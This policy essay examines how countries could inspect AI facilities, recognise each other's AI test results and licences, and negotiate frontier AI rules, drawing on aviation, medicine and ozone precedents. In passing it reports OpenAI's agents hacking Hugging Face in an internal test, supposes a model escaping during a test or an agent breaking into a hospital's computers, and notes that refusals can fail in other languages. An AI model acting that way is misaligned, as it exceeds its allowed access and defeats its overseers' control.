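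Rival countries may want to inspect each other's AI facilities themselves. Since the early 1990s, Argentina and Brazil have had a joint nuclear agency that sends Brazilian inspectors to Argentine sites and Argentine inspectors to Brazilian ones, while the IAEA makes its own checks. The New START treaty allowed the United States and Russia 18 inspections each a year to count nuclear weapons and the missiles and bombers that carry them. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) describes the treaty's short, structured visits as a model for inspecting data centres. Such inspection rights are fragile, however. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

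A joint visit may be the most practical design for the United States and China. At an American data centre, an American official would hold the warrant and lead the visit, and a Chinese inspector would choose which racks to count and check the seals. The roles would be reversed in China. The treaty could treat either government's refusal of a visit as a violation, an option that Baker and colleagues mention. The American president could then keep the power to turn inspectors away, but using it would release China from its obligations or expose the United States to the treaty's penalties.

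## Could countries recognise each other's licences?

Countries could start accepting each other's AI test results soon, but accepting each other's licences would take much longer. Each country would keep its own law. Ruritania's AI office, for example, would admit a Freedonian model without repeating the whole review if Freedonia's tests or licence met a minimum standard both countries had agreed. Developers would avoid duplicate tests, but Ruritania's safety would depend partly on how well Freedonian officials did their job.

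### What a country can accept

If Ruritania recognises Freedonia's *test results*, it treats them as evidence but still makes its own decision. For example, if Freedonia reports that a model gave useful help with 5 out of 100 weapon-making tasks, Ruritania accepts the number but decides for itself whether 5 is too many.

If Ruritania recognises Freedonia's *certificates*, it also accepts Freedonia's verdict, so a model that passes in Freedonia counts as having passed in Ruritania. *Towards Adaptive AI Governance* (2025) proposes such agreements, which would let a model approved under the EU's AI Act also operate in the United States or Asia if it met shared safety requirements.

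A finding of *equivalence* covers a whole foreign regime. The EU makes such findings about data protection, and companies can then send personal data to the approved country without special safeguards. These findings can end suddenly. The EU's top court struck down an arrangement with the United States in 2015 and its replacement, which more than 5,000 companies had joined, in 2020, mainly because of American surveillance powers.

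### Aircraft and pilots

Under Article 33 of the 1944 Chicago Convention, countries must recognise the airworthiness certificates and crew licences issued by the country where an aircraft is registered, as long as that country's requirements meet international minimum standards. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets the standards but issues no licences. A country that departs from a standard must tell ICAO.

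Fifty-two governments negotiated the convention in about a month, but ICAO's compulsory audits of national authorities began only 55 years later. When a 2016 audit found a serious problem in Kyrgyzstan, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train officials.

Some countries also make their own checks. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses whether foreign authorities meet ICAO standards. It downgraded Mexico in May 2021, and Mexican airlines could not add flights to the United States until the FAA restored the rating in September 2023. The FAA judges the authority rather than each airline, so these limits applied to Mexican airlines whatever their own safety records.

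Recognition depends on trust, which governments can withdraw quickly. In March 2019, after two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX had killed 346 people, China grounded the plane two days before the FAA did, and the EU also closed its airspace to it before the FAA acted. It later emerged that the FAA had left much of the safety review to Boeing, and European officials insisted on their own examination before the plane flew in Europe again. An AI agreement would need a similar right to stop a model that another country had approved.

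### Medicine factories

American and European regulators used to inspect many of the same medicine factories. In 1998 the United States and the European Community signed an agreement to rely on each other's inspections, with a three-year transition. When the transition ended, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not accepted the European inspectorates as equivalent.

The two sides tried again in 2014. FDA staff observed European audits of national inspectorates and then assessed each country separately. The new arrangement took effect in November 2017, when the FDA recognised eight countries. The FDA recognised the last of the 28 in July 2019, 21 years after the original agreement. Each side can still inspect a factory in the other's territory if it has a reason to. The arrangement initially left out vaccines and medicines made from blood plasma.

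The FDA still does not accept a European decision that a medicine is safe and effective. It accepts a European inspector's report on the factory, then makes its own decision about the drug. A realistic first aim for AI is a similar arrangement, in which countries accept each other's test reports but make their own licensing decisions. However, AI models change much faster than factories. If Ruritania took 21 years to assess Freedonia's AI office, almost every model the office tested at the start would be obsolete.

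### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a system modelled partly on aviation. An International AI Organization would certify countries, not companies or models. It would check that a country had adopted the international standards and could enforce them. National regulators would still deal with developers.

In one version, a certified country would have to license models trained with more than about 10^24 operations, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Ruritania's release permit would fall well short of this standard. A country without enough experts could ask the organisation to monitor its companies, but the country would keep the power to punish them.

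Members would refuse products whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to export chips to those countries. Trager and colleagues suggest requiring countries to adopt these bans in order to be certified. Enforcement would then be automatic, whereas under many treaties each government hopes another will impose the penalty. They concede that if one large market left, others might drop their bans too.

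No government has set up such an organisation. Belfield's 2025 plan would also use certified national regimes to decide who may import advanced chips. ICT4Peace (2026), a Swiss foundation, proposes binding rules only for extreme risks, such as loss of control and biological misuse, and would let countries set their own rules on most other matters. It argues that binding rules will not attract broad support unless countries also get help with access to AI. That help would give poorer countries a reason to join beyond avoiding a trade ban.

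*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, is a rough comparison of 24 national regimes based on public information. One of the report's two leaders, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, also worked on the Trager proposal. Most of the countries had suitable institutions but were weaker on testing, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The results are not meant as a ranking, but they suggest that most of these countries would struggle to pass a serious audit.

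### Would the trade penalty be lawful?

Ordinary recognition can be compatible with the most-favoured-nation rule. Article VII of GATS lets Ruritania recognise licences granted or requirements met in one country without automatically doing the same for all. But Ruritania must give other WTO members an adequate chance to negotiate a similar arrangement or show that their own licences deserve recognition. The article refers to licensing service suppliers, so Freedonia could argue that it does not cover a permit for a model. For goods, the TBT Agreement requires countries to accept foreign test results whenever possible, if they are satisfied that the tests give equal assurance.

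A developer from a country without recognition can still apply to Ruritania's AI office and take the full set of tests, but a ban on products from uncertified countries would remove that option. Such a ban discriminates by origin, so it would need an exception. Trager and colleagues think it would probably qualify if it was effective, because it would protect life and follow agreed international standards.

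That may be too optimistic. In US–Shrimp, the United States lost partly because it refused shrimp caught with safe nets when the exporting country had no certificate. Trager and colleagues' ban would have the same fault. It could also keep out a chair because its designer had used an uncertified model, and excluding the chair would do little to protect anyone's life. A narrower ban would cover only dangerous models and let a company in an uncertified country qualify by accepting inspections.

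The claim about international standards also depends on who can join the organisation. In a 2012 dispute over tuna labels, the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that a group which countries could join only by invitation was not an international standards body under the TBT Agreement. Trager and colleagues suggest that a few countries might start the AI organisation by themselves. If they do, they should let any WTO member apply from the first day.

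### What countries could recognise now

The EU's AI Act lets foreign testing bodies certify AI systems if their country has an agreement with the EU and the bodies meet requirements equivalent to those for European certifiers. These certificates are for high-risk systems, such as some medical devices, and the Act provides none for frontier models. The European AI Office could still use foreign test results as evidence when evaluating a frontier model.

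If the FRONTIER Act passed, the United States would have licensed verification organisations whose reports other countries might accept. It would be harder for the United States to recognise foreign licences, because a British licence would not be enough under the House of Representatives text. But an organisation with an American licence could subcontract specialist work, perhaps to a British laboratory, and would remain responsible for it. Connecticut already has a pilot programme for such organisations, enacted in June 2026, according to *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026).

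One clause would make an organisation that assessed a model immune from claims under American law if the model caused a catastrophe, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by the assessor's wilful misconduct. If Ruritania relied on the assessor's report, it might want the assessor to accept liability under Ruritanian law.

#### Joint testing

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is the first guidance agreed by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the main group of national AI institutes. The group used to be called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It consists of Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States, and does not include China.

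Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes have run three joint exercises. In the pilot, they tested a model on two software platforms and discussed how differences in method affected the results. The latest exercise covered AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks using tools, and looked at leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, reports that Britain, Singapore and Japan led this exercise. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists participants from every member except the United States.

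The 2026 guidance would help Ruritania judge whether Freedonia had run a test properly. It recommends scoring answers by the same criteria, recording changes to the method, and drawing out a model's full abilities so that a badly worded question doesn't make it look harmless. But it covers only automated tests, mostly of what a model can do. A licensing office would also need guidance on testing agents, trying to defeat safeguards, studying whether a model really helps people do something harmful, and interpreting results. The network plans to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

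Secrecy is an obstacle here, as it is for international inspectors. Canada's institute favours openness about testing methods but would withhold sensitive material about weapons and cyberattacks. The institutes could partly solve this by sharing that material only with each other.

Governments can also stop cooperating. In May 2026 Microsoft, Google and xAI agreed to give the American and British institutes their models before release, according to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*. The Trump administration later asked developers not to share new models with Britain before release, but had dropped the request by October, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). An arrangement that depends on one government letting developers share models with another could fail just when a new model needs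 testing.

Britain and Canada have come closer to planning for recognition. In their October statement, reproduced in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership* (2026), they promise compatible standards "to enable recognition" of AI security practices and say they will explore coordinated evaluations. Neither country commits to accepting the other's assessment of a model.

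#### Technical standards

Companies can already get an internationally recognised certificate, but it is of limited use for licensing. The standard ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to assign responsibility for AI, assess risks and respond to problems. Private firms certify companies against it, and a 2025 standard sets requirements for those firms, as the Washington think tank CEPA explains. International networks of accreditation bodies give countries a basis for trusting each other's certifiers, though *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) says the networks must still extend this work to AI.

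A certificate of this kind shows that a company has a system for managing risk, not that a particular model is safe. Ruritania could accept it in place of the section of its application form on company procedures, and still test the model.

Standards for testing frontier models may follow. The Paris Call's signatories agreed to develop and follow common technical standards, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* that OpenAI asked the United States in September to lead international work on standards for frontier AI, including systems that help to improve themselves. The drafters will need developers' expertise, but developers also have an interest in tests their models can pass.

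### A model tested in Freedonia

Suppose a Freedonian company wants to release a model in Ruritania. Freedonia has already tested and approved the model under a law that copies the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk.

Ruritania's AI office first checks that it has the same model that Freedonia tested. The company supplies a digital fingerprint of the model's weights, which would no longer match if anyone had altered the weights. The office also compares the safeguards and repeats some tests in Ruritanian, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in another language. The office then accepts Freedonia's results on weapons and cyberattacks. If those tests take up seven weeks of a ten-week full review, the company waits about three weeks.

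Ruritania's office cannot rely on Freedonia's tests for risks that Freedonia's law does not count. Suppose criminals could use the model to run telephone scams without human help, costing 40,000 pensioners an average of $30,000 each, or $1.2 billion in total. Freedonia's law counts property damage only if a single incident causes more than $1 billion, and Freedonia would probably treat the scams as thousands of separate incidents. Its examiners would then have had no duty to test for them. Ruritania's law counts the total harm over a year, so its office would have to run its own fraud tests.

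The two countries could also agree on every fact and still reach opposite decisions, in which case better testing would not settle the disagreement. Suppose both estimate a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that the model will contribute to an attack killing 20,000 people, an average of 20 deaths a year. They also expect the model to save 500 lives a year by improving medical care. Freedonia approves it because the benefits outweigh the risk. Ruritania's office must refuse it because the law there forbids any model with more than a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of contributing to an attack that large, whatever its benefits.

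Ruritania should therefore recognise Freedonia's measurements but not its verdict, at least until the two countries agree on which harms count and how much risk is acceptable. They could begin with biological weapons, where they are likely to agree on the harm, and leave fraud to national law.

Differences in how countries write their bans cause similar problems. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counted 127 prohibitions. Most concern subjects such as manipulation and children's safety, where older laws already ban the conduct. Only a handful of jurisdictions ban AI because of what it can do. Some jurisdictions ban a use outright, while others allow it on conditions. A Freedonian certificate that a model meets the conditions for a use is worthless in a country that bans that use outright.

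### Would developers choose the most lenient country?

If every country accepted every other's licence, a developer could apply wherever approval was easiest. Suppose Ruritania's examiners catch a dangerous flaw 90% of the time and Sylvania's catch it 60% of the time. A flawed model would have a 10% chance of passing Ruritania's tests, but a 40% chance of entering Ruritania if a Sylvanian licence were enough. Governments might then weaken their rules to attract applicants. Trager and colleagues propose minimum standards to prevent this "race to the bottom".

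Something similar has happened with medical devices. A manufacturer could choose any approved certifier in the EU and then sell throughout the bloc. In 2012 British journalists posed as the makers of an invented hip implant with serious design flaws, and found a certifier willing to approve it. The EU has since tightened its supervision of certifiers.

The danger is greater for release licences than for training licences. A developer can apply for a release licence in Sylvania by moving only some files, but it would need a large data centre there to get a training licence. Ruritania could reduce the danger by recognising a release licence only from the country where the developer trained the model or has most of its safety staff. Shipping shows why the rule should depend on where the work happens. Shipowners can register in countries they have little connection with, so many governments now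 inspect foreign ships in port and check those from badly performing registries more often.

International pressure can also make lax countries improve their rules. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, publishes lists of countries with weak controls. Trager and colleagues report that 76% of countries complied with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. They add that the task force's effect on money laundering itself is hard to measure. An AI body could have the same difficulty if countries passed good laws but tested models badly.

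If a developer in Sylvania put a dangerous model's files online, another country could not keep the model out by refusing to recognise Sylvania's licence. An agreed minimum standard would help.

Recognition could also raise standards if countries shared the work. Belfield suggests that national institutes could specialise, with one studying how models work internally and another testing whether they help people with biology. A small country could then rely on better tests than it could develop alone. For this to work, Ruritania should require every applicant to disclose licence refusals in other countries, retest a random sample of approved models, and keep the power to suspend recognition immediately if a retest finds a serious flaw the other country missed.

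## Which diplomatic disputes stand in the way?

The United States, where most of the leading AI developers are based, refuses to give any international body control over AI. China wants the United Nations to play a central role, but objects to the export restrictions that several treaty proposals would use for enforcement. A group of 32 countries supports mandatory testing and perhaps a new UN institution, but few of them have frontier developers that they could license.

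### Washington and Beijing

President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that the United States rejected "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control" for AI (Hendrix, 2026, *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI*). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council on 23 September that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance". He argued that a government's main responsibility is to make sure the technology benefits its own citizens and protects their liberty (dpa-AFX, *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*). The administration has also complained that international AI efforts promote burdensome rules and let Chinese companies shape technical standards.

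The US government does accept some cooperation. In June, Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said it was discussing work with other countries on cyberattacks, threats to infrastructure and deepfakes, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’*.

At their Washington summit in late September, Trump and President Xi Jinping set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. They also agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). If an American AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, Washington could use the channel to explain before Beijing treated the intrusion as an attack. The agreement doesn't oblige either country to test or license a model. CBS News' *Trump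 and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that Trump told reporters afterwards that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" because it led China by at least a year.

The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Thorbecke (2026) reported in *The AI arms race has a new front*. On the same trip he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

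China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, describes AI as a shared asset of humanity and supports a central role for the UN. At the Security Council in September, he criticised "certain major Powers" for seeking a technological monopoly and forming exclusive blocs, and warned that incompatible technical standards would endanger everyone. China is also building its own organisation. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that 29 countries signed an agreement in July to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, probably in Shanghai.

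CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* argues that Beijing sees UN governance as a way to weaken American leadership and win influence while Washington withdraws. That may be true, but China's support for UN governance would still give negotiators a basis for talks. The larger problem is that this general support doesn't commit China to capping AI training or admitting inspectors.

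### The 32 countries and the Secretary-General

Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission launched the September statement. By late November, 32 countries and the Commission had signed it, according to the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, quoted in Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the leaders ask companies to adopt safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share incident reports, and UN members to "explore creating" an institution. Although they call the testing mandatory, they don't ask any government to withhold permission from a model that fails, so a country could do everything in the statement without a licensing law.

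Britain and France are promoting their own agreements. Prime Minister Andy Burnham plans to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to develop a global code on AI, according to Breese's *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety* (2026). dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reported that President Emmanuel Macron's Paris Call had the support of 18 heads of state and government by late November.

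On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", backed by independent oversight (Arab News, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). Gill said the framework would be neither a treaty nor a regulation. Guterres wants national approaches that work together, with comparable tests and common terms, rather than one model for every country (WAM, *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards*, 2026). Such tests and terms would make it easier for one country to accept another's test results.

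Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* found no evidence that Washington or Beijing had committed to the idea. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so a successor will have to pursue it. In 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, called for an international agreement on "red lines" for AI, with strong enforcement, to be operating by the end of 2026 (Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*). That deadline is close, and governments have not concluded an agreement.

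### Who sets the thresholds?

A treaty on licensing must define which models need a licence. The September statement refers to "capability thresholds", meaning limits on what a model can do, but does not specify any. Unlike a limit on training compute, a capability limit depends on who runs the test and how.

Suppose a treaty requires a licence for any model that can break into at least 30 of 100 test networks. An American laboratory gives a model ten attempts at each network, and it breaks into 34. A Chinese laboratory allows one attempt, and the same model breaks into 21. The model would need a licence in the United States but not in China, although both governments apply the same threshold. The treaty would therefore also have to specify the testing procedure, and neither government is likely to let the other's experts write it.

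Washington has made agreement harder by keeping its criteria secret. Tanner and colleagues note that Executive Order 14409, which set up the voluntary review of new models, uses a classified process to decide which models it covers. Because the criteria are secret, Ruritania can't match its permit to them. Some developers would prefer common rules. At the G7 summit in June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for an international forum to set globally accepted testing standards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026).

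Governments could agree on a threshold and each adopt it in national law, as the United States and its allies did in 2024 with their matching export controls on quantum computers. This would meet Kratsios's main objection, because no international body would have authority over the United States. But any government could change its threshold without consulting the others.

### Military and government models

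Even the weakest international talks on AI avoid military systems. Governments excluded these systems from the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the Barbados summit. They have discussed autonomous weapons separately in Geneva since 2014 without agreeing on a treaty, and recently extended those talks to 2028. Making an AI licensing treaty depend on a military agreement could delay the licensing treaty for years.

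The United States and China have made similar statements about military AI. China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that humans must always keep the final decision, according to the Hong Kong news service etnet's *中國常駐聯合國代表傅聰：堅持AI發展與安全並重，不應政治化* (2026). After the Shenzhen talks, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included this, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). The principle also covers only how armies use AI, so a military laboratory could follow it and still train a model that escaped during a test.

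Exempting military use is complicated because armies often buy AI models from companies that also serve the public. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 orders American agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. If Ruritania's permit required a developer to block help with cyberattacks for every customer worldwide, an American company that obeyed could lose its Pentagon contracts. Ruritania can avoid this conflict by applying the condition only to services offered in Ruritania.

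Training is harder to divide into civilian and military. If a treaty exempted every run paid for by a defence ministry, a company could train its next commercial model under a military contract. The treaty could instead require a licence once the company used that model, or one derived from it, to serve civilian customers. This would remove the commercial incentive to use the exemption, but leave purely military models uncontrolled.

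### What do countries without frontier developers get?

Most countries have no frontier developer and would be accepting limits on an industry they hope to build. According to Tanner and colleagues, the UN's scientific panel on AI reported in July that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%. In consultations before the Global Dialogue, governments ranked help building their own capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

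Some of these governments fear that safety rules will keep them behind. "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia," Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, told the General Assembly. India did not sign the September statement at its launch. *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, an opinion article in The Indian Express, recommends that India join any open framework but make its support for oversight depend on fair access to computing power and models.

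Existing offers are modest. The declaration from India's AI summit in February, which 88 countries and organisations endorsed, mentions a voluntary charter on wider access to AI resources (Business Standard's *AI Summit declaration urges democratising resources and trusted AI systems*). Guterres has proposed a fund for AI capacity, with initial pledges of about $3 billion, but has not named any donors.

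The Montreal Protocol on ozone-damaging chemicals dealt with a similar complaint. It gave developing countries that used little of the chemicals ten extra years to comply. In 1990 richer countries added a fund to pay for compliance, with $160 million for the first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

An AI treaty would need a different bargain, because sharing AI could help a rival catch up in a strategic technology, while paying a factory to replace a chemical doesn't. Trump has said he is "not looking to open it up" while the United States leads. Washington could guarantee online access to models more easily than it could share their weights, although the June order against two Claude models has damaged trust in such a guarantee. It could offer help with testing more easily still. Models perform much worse in African languages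 and Caribbean creoles, according to Vukosi Marivate, a member of the UN panel, so countries where these languages are spoken need their own tests in any case.

### Does the first country to license lose ground?

Trump refuses to slow down because he fears rivals would use the time to catch up. How much a licence would delay developers depends on what it covers.

Suppose every developer takes four months to train each generation of models, and Ruritania's best company is three generations ahead of its foreign rival. Ruritania introduces a release permit that takes two months. The company can train its next model while it waits, so customers get each model two months late but the company keeps its research lead. If Ruritania instead requires a two-month review before each training run, the company produces two generations a year while the rival produces three, so its lead disappears after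 three years.

A release permit also applies to foreign companies that sell in Ruritania, so it doesn't put local companies at a disadvantage there. A training permit applies only to developers that train in Ruritania, and they can avoid it by moving their data centres elsewhere.

China's experience supports this distinction. Its filing rules already work as a release permit, yet it is still the United States' closest rival. But the rules don't cover training, so China's record doesn't show that a country could cap training alone and keep its position. Helberg's warning that European regulation is creating a technological lag "that will not be reversible in years" is weaker evidence, since the lag could also come from Europe having far less computing power than the United States.

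### Laws first or a treaty first?

Those who want national laws before a treaty argue that a treaty would take too long. Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, said in response to the September statement that companies could carry on as before during years of negotiation. He wants the EU and the United States to enforce the laws they already have, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. UN talks on cyberattacks support his point about time. They began in 2004 and took until 2015 to produce 11 norms of good behaviour, which are still voluntary.

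National laws also let governments test a requirement before they commit to it in a treaty. The EU adopted its AI Act before it ratified the Council of Europe's AI convention, and can use the Act to carry out much of what the convention requires. A country with a working licensing office would know how long tests take and which definitions companies can evade.

Those who want a treaty first reply that governments won't impose expensive limits on their own companies while foreign rivals face none. Trump's remarks about China fit this argument, and Britain's behaviour partly does. Burnham promotes a global code, while his AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has refused to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". But the reasons Narayan gave were that Britain lacks the energy and data centres to build superintelligence and that its copyright law already makes frontier training illegal, not that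 rivals would benefit.

The strongest counterexample is California, which passed a law regulating frontier developers without a treaty, even though several of the largest are based there. New York and Illinois followed. However, these laws mostly require disclosure and audits, which cost a large developer little. No government has yet stopped its leading companies from training larger models.

The 1985 Vienna Convention on protecting the ozone layer contained no limits on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main chemicals destroying the layer, because countries disagreed over whose national law the treaty should copy. The United States had banned most aerosol sprays that used CFCs in 1978, and Canada, Norway and Sweden adopted similar bans around the same time. These countries pressed for a worldwide aerosol ban, while the European Community wanted a limit on production capacity like the one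 it already had.

Aerosols were also easy to restrict, because manufacturers had cheap substitutes. American regulators proposed wider limits on CFCs in 1980 but did not adopt them, and CFC use in refrigeration, foams and solvents kept growing. In 1986 American producers supported international limits while still opposing limits on the United States alone. The 1987 Montreal Protocol required industrial countries to halve their CFC use by the end of the century, and in 1990 Congress passed a law to phase the chemicals out. National laws came before the treaty where compliance was cheap, but the expensive cuts came only after the treaty covered foreign competitors.

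For AI, this suggests that countries can introduce testing, incident reports and release permits now, but are unlikely to cap training without an international agreement. Early laws could still make a treaty harder to negotiate. The EU and the American states use different compute thresholds, and each side may want the treaty to adopt its own, as happened in the negotiations over CFCs.

A country could also pass a training cap that takes effect only when enough others have one. The Montreal Protocol entered into force once 11 countries representing two thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controls had joined. A similar two-thirds rule based on the UN panel's figures for computing power would require the United States but not China, because the United States alone has about 75%. The threshold would have to be above 85% to require both countries.

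### Could middle powers use their market?

Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members act without waiting for Washington or Beijing. These countries would admit AI companies to their combined market only if the companies accepted testing before release and independent audits, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). Macron has similarly suggested that companies should have to accept the Paris Call's principles to gain market access. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wants governments that buy AI to insist on the right to switch it off.

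Even one country can sometimes change a developer's behaviour. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. It restored the service about four weeks later, after adding privacy information and age checks. But companies sometimes withhold products instead, as Meta did in 2024 when it kept a model that could interpret images out of the EU, complaining that European regulation was unpredictable.

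Whether a developer complies or leaves the joint market depends largely on cost. A developer that earns $15 billion a year there would probably comply if the required tests, audits and delays cost it $1 billion. If the countries instead demanded that it abandon a new model it expected to earn $50 billion a year worldwide, it would do better to leave. Countries can therefore use market access to enforce a release permit, but probably not a strict cap on training.

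The companies could also keep their most dangerous work outside the group's rules. A developer might sell an approved model to the group while using a stronger one internally to build its successor. A rule about products on sale would not have covered the internal test in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. The group could close part of this gap by requiring an audit of how a company uses its models internally before it can sell anything. The group would have less influence over open models, which people can download without buying anything from the developer.

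American retaliation is the most serious risk. The US government could impose tariffs or cut off access to models, and businesses that depend on those models would suffer immediately. Macron warned in June that American AI companies would lose value if their government could switch off access at will. That potential loss gives developers a reason to lobby against a cut-off, but it doesn't protect a hospital that has already built its systems around an American model.

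The group would also have to stay united. India, Japan, South Korea and Brazil were not among the original signatories of the September statement. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that after the Paris Call meeting in November, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that countries could monitor models in different ways. If one large member admitted an untested model to attract investment, the others would face pressure to do the same.

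A smaller start would be more realistic. The EU already has legal duties for frontier models and an office that can enforce them, so other countries could accept its test results and strengthen its leverage by adding their markets. They would have to let developers from any country qualify on the same terms, partly to comply with trade law. Governments could also put common safety conditions into their AI contracts. This would need no treaty and, in many countries, no new statute. LaForge and Orr want the middle powers to arrive at the Geneva AI summit in June 2027 with a joint agenda and clear limits on frontier development.
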